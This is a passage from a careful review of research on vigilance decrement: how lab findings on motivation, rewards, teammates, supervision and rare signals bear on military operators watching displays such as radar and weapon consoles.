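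In all three FAA studies, performance with 16 aircraft held steady or improved during the first hour and worsened in the second. The classical decline would have been complete well before the second hour. An experimenter who stopped after 45 minutes would have wrongly concluded that the display prevented the decline rather than delayed it.

Thackray and colleagues describe a 1966 study in which Howell, Johnston and Goldstein had already found a much larger effect. People watched a grid of up to 32 symbols and reported when one appeared or disappeared. With 32 symbols and 36 signals an hour, their average delay rose from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes. With 90 signals an hour, the delay did not increase.

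One theory, from Jerison and Pickett, fits this pattern but not Adams's result. In their account, people keep looking carefully as long as looking is worthwhile, and on a crowded screen with few signals they usually find nothing. By this theory, Adams's crowded display should have produced the worst decline of all. With 36 symbols and 12 signals an hour, a given symbol changed about once in three hours, compared with more than once an hour in the crowded conditions of the other two experiments. Yet his subjects slowed by about a second.

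Thackray and colleagues found no ready explanation for the conflict. The experiments differed in at least two ways that might matter. Adams gave his subjects a practice session on an earlier day, while the FAA students had three minutes of practice. Howell's subjects also had to remember what had been on the grid to notice that something had gone. These studies did not directly test either possibility, so it remains unsettled how much a crowded display worsens the decline.

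### Natural scenes and network traffic

Head and Helton (2012) tested whether realistic displays hold attention better, using non-repeating pictures of forests and towns instead of lines and letters in two experiments. According to See, detections still fell and responses slowed. Head and Helton concluded that a decline can occur in any task in which people must keep telling targets from non-targets, however natural the material looks.

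Their pictures appeared one after another, so the task was less like watching a drone feed than the realistic scenery might suggest. Donald and Donald (2011) came closer by showing 42 working security-camera operators 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants and asking them to look for four kinds of behaviour, such as picking up a small object. About 23 percent of the operators lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. These figures measure attention rather than detection, but they are some evidence that realistic video doesn't by itself keep an experienced observer's attention.

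The US Air Force obtained a more direct result with people who search network traffic for attacks. In Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), *Cyber Vigilance*, 24 volunteers watched two columns of six lines. Each line gave an internet address and a port number, which identifies a channel of communication on a computer. A new line appeared at the top of each column at regular intervals, and the bottom line dropped off. The signal was a top line that exactly matched another line in its column, and the volunteers had three seconds to report it.

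The researchers varied the speed (8 or 16 updates a minute) and the share of updates that contained a signal (5 or 20 percent), with six people in each combination. People detected about 80 percent of signals over the first three ten-minute periods and 69 percent in the last period. Detection was also worse at the faster rate, particularly when signals were rare. The researchers recommended shifts of 30 minutes.

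The overall fall was statistically reliable, but it was uneven:

| Speed and share of signals | Detected in minutes 20–30 | Detected in minutes 30–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 5 percent | 96% | 75% |
| Slow, 20 percent | 89% | 80% |
| Fast, 5 percent | 58% | 44% |
| Fast, 20 percent | 77% | 78% |

The largest fall, in the top row, depends on very few signals. At 8 updates a minute and 5 percent signals, each person saw only four signals in ten minutes, so the group's detections fell from 23 out of 24 to 18. The published scatter in the scores fits only two patterns: either one person missed all four signals and two others missed one each, or two people missed three each. In either case, at least half of the group still detected every signal. Together with the lack of any decline in the bottom row, this makes the experiment good evidence that a decline can occur on an information-rich display,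 but poor evidence for a 30-minute limit on shifts.

False alarms were below 1 percent, too few to show whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed.

The three-second limit also affects the comparison with the radar studies. Thackray and colleagues allowed a minute, and with 16 aircraft their students took 7.6 seconds on average. Under a three-second limit, the same students would probably have missed most of the signals, and their detection rate would have been poor instead of near-perfect. A near-perfect detection rate on a complex display therefore has to be interpreted together with the time allowed.

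### What a richer display changes

Critics who say that operators have richer displays may mean that the displays are more realistic or interesting, that they contain more information, or that their signals stay visible until someone notices them. The experiments suggest that these properties have separate effects.

Realistic tasks seem to do little to prevent vigilance from declining. People's performance fell over time when they looked for targets in natural scenes, and also when they looked for matches in simulated network traffic, even though the researchers had told them that the work was important to the Air Force.

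More information makes people slower at every stage of the watch. It is less clear whether it also makes the decline steeper, because the FAA studies and Howell's found that it did and Adams's did not. Some complex tasks produce a smaller decline or none, and Sawyer and colleagues note that this is most common when the work combines several different kinds of task. An operator who tracks aircraft, talks on the radio and keeps a log might benefit from that variety, but one who repeatedly reads 16 altitudes has more work without more variety.

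Signals that stay visible have the clearest effect. An operator whose attention lapses can respond late to a signal that he would have missed on Mackworth's clock. But a lasting signal does not keep the operator alert. In one of Adams's experiments, people watched a single small display for a number that appeared for five seconds at a time, and they became slower over three hours.

None of these experiments varied all three properties together, so separating their effects depends on comparing studies that also differed in practice, session length and scoring. The subjects were mostly students and paid volunteers, and finding out whether experience changes the result requires evidence from people at live consoles.

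For a particular post, it helps to convert the delays into distance. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers about 250 metres in a second, so with the slowing that Adams usually found, it would travel at most a quarter of a kilometre further before an air-defence crew responded. In the FAA experiment with 16 aircraft, the slowest of each student's ten detections in the last half-hour took 23 seconds on average, long enough for the same aircraft to travel almost 6 kilometres. A crew with two minutes to act could still respond in time after that delay, but a crew with 20 seconds would be too late, even though the experiment recorded the signal as detected.

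## Allowing for stakes and motivation

Critics of the comparison object that operators have far more reason to stay alert than laboratory subjects. The next step is to decide how much to discount the decline in vigilance seen in the laboratory because operators are more motivated.

Motivation could help an operator detect more signals throughout a watch, or it could reduce the decline in detection over time. Suppose laboratory subjects detect 77 percent of signals at the start and 60 percent at the end. An operator whose motivation adds ten points throughout falls from 87 to 70 percent, so his performance declines just as much. If motivation instead prevents the decline, he stays at 77 percent. An experiment that reports only that rewarded people did better doesn't show which of these happened.

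### Twenty cents a signal

The US Army studied this problem early, at its air-defence research unit at Fort Bliss, Texas. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, report fourteen experiments there with about 600 inexperienced National Guard trainees. The trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit in turn, four a second, so that a single light seemed to move around the circle. The signal was a lamp that failed to light. The task was close to Mackworth's clock.

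In the experiment on money, 20 trainees worked for an hour that contained 12 signals. They earned 20 cents for each signal they reported and lost 20 cents for each one they missed, so a perfect score was worth $2.40. Another 20 trainees did the same work without payments. The paid group detected significantly more signals in the first 20 minutes but did no better than the unpaid group in the other 40, so payment made the decline in detection steeper.

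Both groups then rested and worked for another 90 minutes without payments. The trainees whose payments had stopped kept up with those who had never been paid for half an hour, then did significantly worse. Bergum and Lehr warned that indiscriminate rewards "may result in a net loss in detection proficiency".

The early gain may have come from a change of criterion rather than better attention. The scheme did not penalise false alarms, so a trainee could earn more by pressing whenever he was in doubt. Bergum and Lehr give no false alarm figures for this experiment that would show whether this happened. Each trainee also saw only about four signals in each 20-minute period, so the measurements were coarse.

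Another Fort Bliss experiment used information instead of money. Twenty trainees knew their session would last 135 minutes and could check the time, while 20 others gave up their watches and did not know its length. The informed group did worse through the middle of the session, but it improved by 18 percent between the fourth and last of five periods and drew level with the others again. The uninformed group did not improve at the end. If the informed trainees had run out of capacity to attend, they should not have recovered without a rest, so they had probably been holding back effort. An operator who knows when his relief arrives might do the same.

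Bergum and Lehr concluded that their data strongly supported a motivational explanation of vigilance, partly because visits from a superior helped far more than money did. However, their results with payment are evidence that a reward can motivate people at first and then lose its effect within the hour.

### Eighteen dollars at the end

Later experiments paid more attention to when people stand to lose the money. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, used a task in which grey photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. Nine out of ten show a city and the rest a mountain. The subject presses a key for every city but not for a mountain, so the correct response to the signal is not to press.

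In 2014 the same laboratory gave this task to four groups. One group received no reward, one could shorten its session by doing well, and two earned money. One of the paid groups was regularly told how much it had earned. The rewarded groups were more accurate overall and had steadier response times. Performance still declined in all four groups, and the researchers could not detect a difference in the rate of decline.

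Esterman and colleagues saw a possible flaw in that result. When each error costs a little money, the amount still at stake shrinks as the session goes on, so a subject might sensibly ease off. If $18 is spread evenly over ten minutes, only $1.80 depends on the last minute. They therefore compared two ways of losing the $18. In one, each mistaken press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the other, pressing the key for a single green-bordered mountain cost the whole $18. Subjects believed that this mountain could appear at any time, but it always came after ten minutes, and the researchers analysed only the period before it.

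The table gives the change in sensitivity (d′) per minute. Each row is a different group of 17 or 18 people aged 18 to 30, recruited at universities, who did the task twice.

| First run | Change in d′ per minute | Second run | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| One large loss | −0.105 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No reward | −0.105 | One large loss | −0.003 |
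| One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

A d′ decline of 0.1 per minute adds up to one unit over ten minutes, a big drop for people who averaged around 3. The decline disappeared in the three groups that faced the large loss on their second run. Practice alone cannot explain this, because d′ still declined in the group that faced small losses on its second run.

The results from first runs conflict. One group that started with the large loss declined as steeply as unrewarded people did. Another showed no reliable decline, but its estimate of −0.03, from 18 people, is too imprecise to rule out a decline almost as steep as the one under small losses. Esterman and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar task makes extra demands that motivation cannot offset until people have some experience with it. If so, a practised operator would gain more from caring about the result than a novice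 would.

Scores near the top of the scale might also have hidden a decline. A perfect score in a two-minute period with about 15 mountains and 135 cities is a d′ of roughly 4.5 under the usual correction, and one group averaged 3.76 on its large-loss run. But response times, which have no such ceiling, did not become more erratic on those runs either. The experiments are therefore good evidence that stakes can prevent a decline for ten minutes.

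Ten minutes falls within the 20 minutes in which payment worked at Fort Bliss, so the two results may not conflict. Allowing for inflation, $2.40 in the early 1960s was worth about the same as $18 in 2016, so the size of the reward is unlikely to explain the difference. How facing one large loss affects people over a two-hour watch remains unknown, and an experiment to test that would be more useful to a military reader.

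Other studies do not all agree even that rewards raise overall performance. Trach (2025) lists the 2016 experiments and a 2021 study by Robison and colleagues as replications of the benefit found in 2014. But Robison's (2018) doctoral dissertation offered people money or early release from the experiment and found that neither changed their performance. Those offered early release said they felt more motivated and alert, and that their minds wandered less. An operator's sincere report that he is trying hard is therefore weak evidence of how much he detects.

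### Telling people that the work matters

Armed forces rarely pay people for each signal they detect. They are more likely to brief them on why a watch matters, and experiments on instructions are closer to that practice. In *Instruction effects on watch keeping in a “simple” vigilance task* (1971), researchers told one group that the task would be challenging and another that it would be monotonous. Detections fell over time in both experiments. In the second, the two groups detected a similar percentage of signals. The group that expected monotony made fewer false alarms over time, which suggests that its criterion was becoming stricter.

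In one experiment described earlier, Mackworth's warning that an aircraft was entering a danger zone made no difference to his subjects. In another, volunteers searching network traffic got worse although they had heard that the work was important to the Air Force. Such messages are easy to give, and subjects may not believe them. The results are some evidence against relying on a briefing to keep people alert, but a soldier under fire has reasons to stay alert that a briefing cannot reproduce.

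### What the theories predict

Psychologists disagree about why performance falls, and their explanations lead to different predictions about an operator who has a great deal at stake.

| Explanation | Why performance falls | What higher stakes should do |
|---|---|---|
| Resource theory | Watching is hard work and uses up a capacity that only rest restores | Leave the decline in place, or make it steeper |
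| Mindlessness | The task becomes routine and attention drifts away from it | Improve attention |
| Opportunity cost | Other things to think about come to seem more worthwhile than the task | Prevent the decline for as long as the stakes stay high |
| Resource control | Capacity stays the same, but control over it weakens and it goes to mind-wandering | Reduce the decline if effort restores control |

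Joel Warm and Raja Parasuraman, two of the main defenders of resource theory, worked on an experiment to test it against the mindlessness theory. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues asked 64 students to act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, three dots flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. In one picture out of twenty, an outer dot was too far from the centre, which meant the part was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts. The other half pressed for every good part and held back for faulty ones, a routine that supporters of the mindlessness theory had designed to make people act without thinking.

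Detections fell in both groups. On a 0-to-100 workload questionnaire, both groups gave similar ratings near the upper end, while students who sorted cards for four minutes rated that task near the lower end. The inspectors were also more distressed afterward than the card-sorters. As the session went on, the inspectors thought more often about how well they were doing, whereas people who had stopped thinking about the task should have done so less often. Grier and colleagues concluded that people fail at vigilance tasks while working hard at them.

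The result counts against the idea that observers are simply idle and inattentive, but it is weaker evidence that they have used up some mental capacity. The workload ratings came from a single questionnaire at the end of the session, and the experiment did not vary how much capacity anyone had left. People also feel strain under the opportunity-cost theory, because the feeling of effort is the mind's signal that something else would be more rewarding. Someone who spends 50 minutes repeatedly bringing their attention back to three dots could therefore report a high workload under either theory.

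A better test is to let people's performance decline and then give them a reason to try. Esterman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people got worse over two hours of work and their pupils widened less in response to each item, a sign of lower alertness. Both recovered when the researchers offered an incentive. *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* reports that, during a prolonged visual task, money improved accuracy and speed only after people's vigilance had dropped. Money also restored the size of one brain response to its earlier level, but that response remained delayed.

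These recoveries are hard to explain if observers have lost capacity that only rest can restore. In an older example, detections by Mackworth's subjects rose sharply after one telephone message. But a burst of effort at the end of a session doesn't prove that anyone could have kept it up throughout. The Fort Bliss trainees had a money incentive from the start, and its effect faded. The combined evidence fits a mixed view, in which a tired observer keeps some reserve capacity and can draw on it for a while when given a good reason. None of these experiments measured how long the reserve lasts, which matters most for a military post.

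### Watches that someone else imposes

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that psychologists have partly created the vigilance decrement by forcing people to monitor displays that nobody would choose to watch. He calls the decrement iatrogenic, the medical term for an illness caused by treatment. In his view, observers pay less attention because they are adapting sensibly to a bad situation, not because they have lost a capacity. He thinks long watches are stressful because an outside authority always decides that the observer must keep watching. He holds display designers responsible for improving matters, and says that work should not require such monitoring at all.

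By Hancock's reasoning, a sentry's vigilance should decline for the same reason a student's does in a laboratory, which is that someone else has imposed the task. The military watch is perhaps imposed more firmly. Other people choose the sentry's hours, his display and what he must report, and he commits an offence if he leaves, while a laboratory subject is usually free to go. Hancock's argument is therefore weak support for the claim that soldiers differ, even though people with a real purpose might escape a decline caused by the artificial demands of an experiment.

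The argument applies to soldiers only where they have some control over the watch. A patrol that has stopped for the night in hostile country keeps watch to protect itself, and its members can decide where to look and when to swap places. The crew at a console follows a schedule and a display that others designed. Both groups may be equally brave and convinced of the danger, so motivation alone would not distinguish them. Hancock's article interprets existing findings. To test its argument, researchers would need to give the same display to people under orders and to people who control their own watch, and no study described here has yet done this with soldiers.

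If Hancock is right, it is misleading for writers on autonomous weapons to call the decline a fixed limit of the human brain. They can still reasonably expect it in someone whom a weapon's designers have left to watch a machine, since that is the kind of work he criticises.

### Whether the limits resist motivation

In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) make the strongest recent case against relying on motivation. They argue that attention may have biological limits that better training, clearer displays and stronger motivation cannot remove, so designers should share monitoring between people and machines instead of expecting people to stay attentive. They also think that passively watching an automated system for rare failures is very badly suited to human attention.

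Their statement that the decline resists "motivational override" rests on Mackworth's 1948 paper, which is weak support. Mackworth did find that a warning of danger made no difference, but he also found the sharp recovery after the telephone message. They also make the opposite point, that motivation has a real but modest effect, and cite a study of students who took part early or late in a university term. They do not cite the reward experiments of 2014 and 2016, which tested the question much more directly. In 2014 the decline persisted despite rewards, but in 2016 it disappeared in all three groups that faced one large loss on their second run.

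Some of their other evidence is indirect. They say that motivation cannot speed up the recovery of attention after lost sleep, but they cite a paper on making a reaction-time test more sensitive to sleep loss, and they accept that the parallel with long watches is not fully established. They also point out that the attention of experienced meditators, who train it for years, still fluctuates and eventually gets worse. This suggests skill has limits, though meditators are not under threat.

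They also report that studies of working professionals often find effect sizes above 0.70, and wrongly take this to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. These effect sizes are partial eta squared, which leaves out lasting differences between people. In the money experiment at Fort Bliss, time on watch accounts for 24 percent of the variation by this measure but only 11 percent of all the variation in detections. An effect of 0.70 can therefore mean that nearly everyone gets worse in a similar way, while the differences between good and bad observers remain larger than the decline.

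The evidence is consistent with a more careful version of their claim, that motivation "cannot reliably override" limits on capacity. The first runs in the 2016 experiments conflicted, and the payments at Fort Bliss were short-lived. This version is probably enough for someone designing a post, who needs to know whether he can count on motivation through a long, quiet watch, because no experiment gives him a good reason to. It does not establish that human supervision must fail because the brain cannot do otherwise, and Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that the limits are fixed.

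### From dollars to lives

No ethical experiment can put a subject's life at risk, and the largest stake in these studies was $18. Lethal stakes might hold attention far better, but they might also frighten people, make them respond too readily or stop feeling real after some months. The experiments cannot show which of these would happen, so it would be a mistake to use the effects of money to predict whether mortal danger would improve or worsen performance.

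The timing of the stakes may matter. The subjects who held steady knew that a decisive picture would appear within minutes. An operator who meets one real threat in every 2,000 hours on watch has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of meeting one in any given half-hour. He may know that a missed missile would kill people, but have learned from hundreds of quiet shifts to expect nothing to happen soon. If attention follows what seems worthwhile at the moment, as the opportunity-cost theory holds, a catastrophe that never seems imminent may hold his attention less firmly than $18 that is certain to be decided soon.

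Stakes also affect how much evidence an operator demands, quite apart from how alert he is. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors. If p is the signal probability, the share of items that are signals, then:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

The earlier example had a d′ of 2.5, signals in 2 percent of items and equal costs, which gave a c of 1.56 and a hit rate of 38 percent. If a miss becomes ten times as costly as a false alarm, the best c falls to 0.64. Hits rise to 73 percent, and false alarms rise from about 0.25 percent of non-signals to 3 percent. The operator's sensitivity has not changed, but this improvement would appear as a benefit of motivation in an experiment that counts only hits.

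The rarity of signals can offset even very high stakes. If one item in 100,000 is a signal and a miss is still ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is about 3.7, and the operator reports fewer than one signal in a hundred. To report 73 percent again, he would have to treat a miss as roughly 20,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be reasonable for a sentry whose false alarm only wakes a sergeant, but not for a Patriot crew, whose false alarms may let real missiles through. Operators don't compute this formula, but they do adjust to how often signals appear, so the calculation gives an idea of how strong the effect of rarity can be.

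How far to discount the laboratory findings therefore depends on the post. On a short watch with frequent real threats and practised operators, planners can reasonably expect better overall performance than in the laboratory, and perhaps little decline. On a long watch where nothing has happened for months, motivation may still improve initial performance, but planners have no good experimental evidence that it removes the decline.

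## Allowing for teammates and superiors

When an operator's motivation fades on a quiet watch, any other people in the room can help in three ways, which a planner needs to judge separately. Two people watching one display have two chances to notice each signal, even if neither watches any better. A colleague's company may change how well each of them watches. An operator may also watch differently because a superior is checking him.

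### Two chances to notice

Suppose two observers each detect 60 percent of signals and raise false alarms on 4 percent of non-signals, and either can report for the crew. If their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of signals and the crew detects 84 percent. The crew also raises more false alarms than either observer alone. Neither observer raises one on 0.96 × 0.96 = about 92 percent of non-signals, so the crew raises one on about 8 percent.

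Misses are often not independent. If m is each observer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share of signals that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.4 and r at 0.5, both miss 28 percent, and the crew detects 72 percent.

| Arrangement | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One observer | 60% | 4% |
| Either of two can report, errors independent | 84% | 7.8% |
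| Either of two can report, errors correlated at 0.5 | 72% | 5.9% |
| Both must agree, errors independent | 36% | 0.2% |

Part of the gain arises because the pair reports signals more readily than one observer does. If a single observer with the same sensitivity relaxed his criterion until he raised false alarms on 7.8 percent of non-signals, as the pair does, he would detect 72 percent of signals. The second observer therefore accounts for only about half of the rise from 60 to 84 percent. When signals are rare, the added false alarms far outnumber the added detections. Among 1,000 items of which 20 are signals, the independent pair catches about five more signals than one observer and raises about 38 more false alarms.

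The best rule depends on which error matters more. See cites a 1986 study of factory inspection by Drury, Karwan and Vanderwarker, who found that two inspectors told good products from faulty ones best when both had to reject an item. In the table, d′ is also higher under that rule, at about 2.6 compared with 2.4 when either can report. But if a crew had to agree before stopping an attack, it would stop only 36 percent of mistaken attacks.

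Pooling also makes a decline look smaller. If each observer's detection rate falls from 77 to 60 percent over the watch, the rate for an independent pair falls from 95 to 84 percent. The pair loses 11 points instead of 17, although each member declines as much as he would alone.

At Fort Bliss, Bergum and Lehr had trainees watch the ring of lamps for 90 minutes, with 24 signals an hour. Some worked alone. Others worked in pairs whose members could tell each other about signals, and each pair was scored as one. The pairs performed well throughout, while the lone trainees' performance fell in the second half-hour and did not recover. The difference in decline was statistically significant, but the analysis used 14 scores for the seven pairs. It may have counted each pair twice, which could overstate the significance.

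In the same experiment, other pairs could talk about anything except the signals, and the researchers scored each member separately. Their individual performance declined significantly, and no less reliably than that of people who worked alone. The steady performance of the pairs who shared signals is therefore good evidence that a crew can maintain its output, but not that its members stay alert.

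Teams detect fewer signals than the same number of independent observers would. In 1964 the psychologist Earl Wiener had people monitor a display for 48 minutes, alone or in teams of two or three that shared one response switch. According to See, every team settled within about five minutes on the same method, in which everybody watched and pointed out signals to whoever held the switch. Two people detected significantly more signals than one, but three did not detect significantly more than two. Both sizes of team did worse than independent observers would have. Three people in separate booths, whose responses Wiener combined afterwards, did better than three people sitting together. These results cover performance over the whole watch, so they don't show whether working in a team changed how much anyone's performance declined.

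Later experiments on simulated drone control also found that pairs detected more targets than individuals. *Team Vigilance* (Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011) had people watch for 40 minutes, alone or in pairs, for drones on a collision course. An opaque divider separated the partners, who did not communicate, and a detection by either counted for both. Pairs found 25 percent more targets. Two independent observers would gain that much if each detected 75 percent alone, but 40 percent if each detected 60 percent. Whether the pairs fell short of independent observers, and by how much, therefore depends on how well the individuals did.

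*The Independence And Interdependence Of Coacting Observers In Regard To Performance Efficiency* (2016) used a similar task, and again groups working side by side but independently detected significantly more signals than single observers. This result concerns overall detection, which additional observers could raise without changing how it declines over time.

### The company of a colleague

Testing whether company makes a person watch better requires scoring each person separately. *Vigilance performance as a function of paired monitoring* (Bergum and Lehr, 1962) compared 20 people working in pairs with 20 working alone for 90 minutes, with 24 signals an hour in the first experiment and 6 in the second, which used new groups. Pairing produced no reliable overall gain in either experiment, though the paired trainees scored somewhat better at the higher signal rate. With only 20 people in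 each group, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. The 1963 report appears to describe the same two experiments and adds that detections fell over time in both paired and lone monitors.

Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, also found that the mere presence of another person did not significantly improve performance. A colleague doing the same task may help more. *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* predicted that such a colleague would reduce false alarms but increase workload and stress, though its title suggests that workload may fall instead.

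Working in pairs seems to make the job less unpleasant, as paired participants in both drone experiments reported less distress afterwards. The results on effort were mixed. Brain recordings in the 2011 study suggested that paired observers worked harder, but the questionnaire in the 2016 study showed no significant difference. Less distressed operators may be easier to retain, which matters to an armed service even if their detection doesn't improve.

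Teammates can also distract each other. See describes a 1995 experiment by Hollenbeck and colleagues in which 20 four-person teams ran a simulated naval command post for two three-hour sessions. Each member watched different attributes of incoming aircraft and could send text messages to the rest. In the team that performed worst, every message from about halfway through the session was social. This was one team of 20, and its members may have started chatting because they had already lost interest.

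Relief is a stronger reason than company to want a colleague. At Fort Bliss, the performance of trainees who left the booth for ten minutes after each half-hour stayed almost level over 90 minutes of watching, while that of trainees who worked without a break declined. This was true at both signal rates. Rest therefore largely prevented the decline, which company had not done, and a lone operator can rest only if somebody else takes over the display.

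### A visit from the colonel

Bergum and Lehr also tested the effect of rank. They told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would visit their booths occasionally during a 135-minute session. The visitor came about four times, stayed until at least one signal appeared, and pointed out any that the trainee missed. Another 20 trainees worked without visits.

The supervised trainees detected far more signals in all five periods, and the gap reached 46 percent in the last. Supervision had a larger effect than rest, and a much larger and longer-lasting effect than money. Detections still fell in both groups between the first period and the second. The unsupervised trainees' detections fell further in the third, which suggests that supervision may also have reduced the decline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

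Some details of the experiment weaken the comparison. The researchers told the unsupervised trainees that they could do anything that did not interfere with the task, which may have encouraged them to relax. The published analysis also covers only 30 people, although the text describes 40.

The visits combined rank with feedback and an interruption. Feedback probably does not explain the result, because feedback alone made no reliable difference in another Fort Bliss experiment. There was no low-ranking visitor for comparison, but the colonel and the sergeant, with ten trainees each, had similar effects, so rank may have mattered less than having somebody come to check.

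Bergum and Lehr thought the threat of being watched helped. They compared three experiments and found that paired trainees made 69 percent as many errors as lone ones, people with the experimenter in the room made 41 percent as many as their control group, and visited trainees made 36 percent as many as theirs. The ordering fits their idea, but one of the three experiments was another researcher's, and the control groups' performance differed.

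Newer experiments also found that being checked matters, though it improved a different aspect of performance. In *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, Claypoole and Szalma (2017) found that people raised fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present. In their 2018 study, *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, false alarms also fell significantly when the other person was there to evaluate the observer. That study had 132 observers and a 24-minute task, making it larger than the Fort Bliss experiment but much shorter. Both results concern the overall level of performance.

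A drop in false alarms is an improvement only if the hit rate does not fall too, because an observer who fears looking foolish may have adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. At a weapon console, an operator with the same fear might hesitate to stop an attack in front of his commander. These experiments did not test that situation.

In their last experiment, Bergum and Lehr combined the three measures that had worked best. Seventy trainees watched for 150 minutes under four combinations of pairing, rest breaks and visits from a sergeant. No combination was reliably better than another. Detections still fell slightly, by an average of no more than about half a signal out of the seven or eight in each period, according to the published analysis. Every group had at least one of the measures, so the experiment cannot show how much they achieved together. Using a partner for relief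 also conflicted with using one as a second observer. When partners took breaks in turn, only one person was watching for 40 percent of the session.

### Why a crew misses the same things

In the two experiments on pairing, the scores of partners who worked independently correlated at 0.71 and 0.77, although the researchers had paired them at random. Both correlations were statistically significant, but they are imprecise because each experiment had only ten pairs. The researchers listened in at random, examined the pattern of responses, and concluded that partners were not tipping each other off. They suspected that conversation caused the correlation, perhaps because some pairs talked more than others.

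A correlation between partners' scores means that good observers tended to have good partners, but the pair might still miss different signals. Suppose that in half the crews both members detect 80 percent of signals, and in the other half both detect 40 percent. The average observer detects 60 percent. If partners miss signals independently, the crews detect 96 and 64 percent, or 80 percent on average, instead of the 84 percent expected if partners' scores were uncorrelated. A service that looked only at the average would also overlook the weak crews.

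Members of a military crew have further reasons to miss the same signal:

- **The display.** A blip that is faint for one operator is faint for his neighbour. When false tracks cluttered the Patriot crew's screen in 2003, another person reading it would have seen the same false tracks.
- **The hour.** People who start a watch together pass through the same decline together, and they are sleepy at the same time of night.
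- **Expectation.** They have heard the same briefing and sat through the same quiet shifts, so both may demand a great deal of evidence before they report anything.
- **Automated advice.** If software labels an airliner as a missile, everybody in the room sees the wrong label.

Automated advice can limit how many signals a crew detects, however many people join it. Suppose an aid gives the right advice on 80 percent of signals, and each observer detects 75 percent of those but none of the other 20 percent. Each observer detects 60 percent overall, as before. Two together detect 75 percent, and adding more observers cannot raise the total above 80 percent. A planner who wants a second operator to add protection therefore has to give that operator something different, such as a later start, another sensor, or the raw picture before the software's advice.

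See cites a 1969 factory study in which repeated inspections kept finding additional critical defects until about the sixth, provided the inspections were independent. But Wiener's teams, who shared one display and one switch, did not gain significantly from a third person.

### Assuming that someone else is watching

Two observers who know they are watching the same screen may also take less care, and they can miss a signal because each assumes the other will catch it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It could explain why Wiener's teams fell short, but so could their shared switch or, in some teams, their conversation, and his experiment did not separate these causes.

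A second observer can still improve detection even if both people put in less effort. If two independent observers each drop from detecting 60 percent of signals to 50 percent because they rely on each other, the crew still detects 75 percent. Each would have to drop to about 37 percent before the pair did no better than one observer working alone at 60 percent. If their misses correlate at 0.5, the pair loses its advantage when each drops to about 48 percent.

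The laboratory evidence gives little sign of losses that large. The paired trainees at Fort Bliss did not do reliably worse than those working alone, and the brain recordings in the drone experiment suggested that people made more effort in pairs. But the Fort Bliss researchers scored everybody separately, so nobody could rely on a partner to hide poor performance. The partners in the drone experiment had not developed the routine of a long posting, in which people learn over months who usually speaks up first.

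Sharpe and colleagues warn that when a team uses an AI monitoring aid, each member may reasonably assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure they would otherwise have had to find themselves. They know of very little empirical work on how such teams divide this responsibility, and they consider it an open question whether any team arrangement can make up for the limits of individual attention. The experiments described here tested people without such an aid, so a planner cannot use their 25 percent gain to estimate what a second operator adds at a console where software has already classified every track.

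## Checking the evidence from military watchkeepers

Most people in the experiments discussed so far were students, trainees or paid volunteers, so the fifth step is to look for data from the post itself or a similar one. A planner would want to know how many signals trained operators detected on real watches, how long they took to detect them, and whether either figure got worse during the watch. Few studies provide this, and people often cite those that do for more than they can support.

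### Why operational records are thin

On many posts, targets are so rare that there is almost no performance to score. Arrabito, Abel and Lam, in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*, note that sonar operators, who search for submarines by sound, may wait days or weeks for a single target. Their watches typically last two or three hours in a helicopter, four to eight in a fixed-wing aircraft and eight to twelve in a ship. An operator who met one target a month and missed one in five would miss two or three a year, too few to show whether misses come late in the watch.

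Military logs record the submarines that watchkeepers detect, but not those that slip past unnoticed. British scientists met this problem during the Second World War, when they analysed sightings of German submarines (U-boats) by Coastal Command, the Royal Air Force's maritime arm. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) gives their figures for all sightings up to May 1941. Nearly 40 percent of the U-boats were already diving when the crew first saw them, and another 20 percent had only a periscope above water, so at least 60 percent had seen the aircraft first. Other boats must have dived before any crew saw them, and these were not recorded.

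Some of the data that exist are secret. Arrabito and colleagues write that data on sonar operators' detection performance are not available and that recordings of sonar signals are often classified. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a service has no figures or is withholding them.

Researchers also have to avoid disturbing a live watch, and they need very large studies because targets are rare. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but only four that tested it in real work, two of them on radar. The count probably misses some military work, because defence laboratories publish many of their results as technical reports. Even so, researchers are still working out how to do such studies. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory*, published in the journal *Human Factors*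 in March 2026, offers them practical guidance.

One of the two radar studies comes close to showing the classical decline in the field. Operators searching for submarines got worse after 30 minutes, and those searching for aircraft got worse after 45 minutes. But the report is brief, gives few details of its methods and omits the number of operators, so readers cannot judge how precise those times are.

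### Ten hours on patrol

Coastal Command's scientists found a way to estimate how much crews were missing without a record of each miss. They reasoned that sightings should increase with the area searched and with the number of U-boats on the surface in that area:

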